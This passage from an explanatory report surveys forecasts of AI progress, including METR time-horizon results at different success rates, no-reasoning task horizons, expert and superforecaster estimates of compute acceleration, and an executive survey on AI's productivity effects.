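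METR's own results show a similar difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 50% horizon grew from 4.9 to 12 hours between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 2.4, while the 80% horizon grew from 49 to 70 minutes, a factor of 1.4. The appropriate success rate depends on the use. A programmer who can quickly check the result may benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants to replace the programmer needs a much higher rate.

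Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a prediction, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, for tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that the 50% horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already seems to have a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is uncertain because the model solves almost all the available tasks. TheZvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

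Forecasts of further acceleration vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey on the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts address different questions, since a system could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress.

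Forecasters who agree on the future of AI research can still disagree about its effects on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI progress could accelerate on tasks with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics, while other abilities improve slowly. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They could be underestimating the gains if AI improves much faster than before, but so far rapid growth in benchmark scores has had little measurable effect in most firms.
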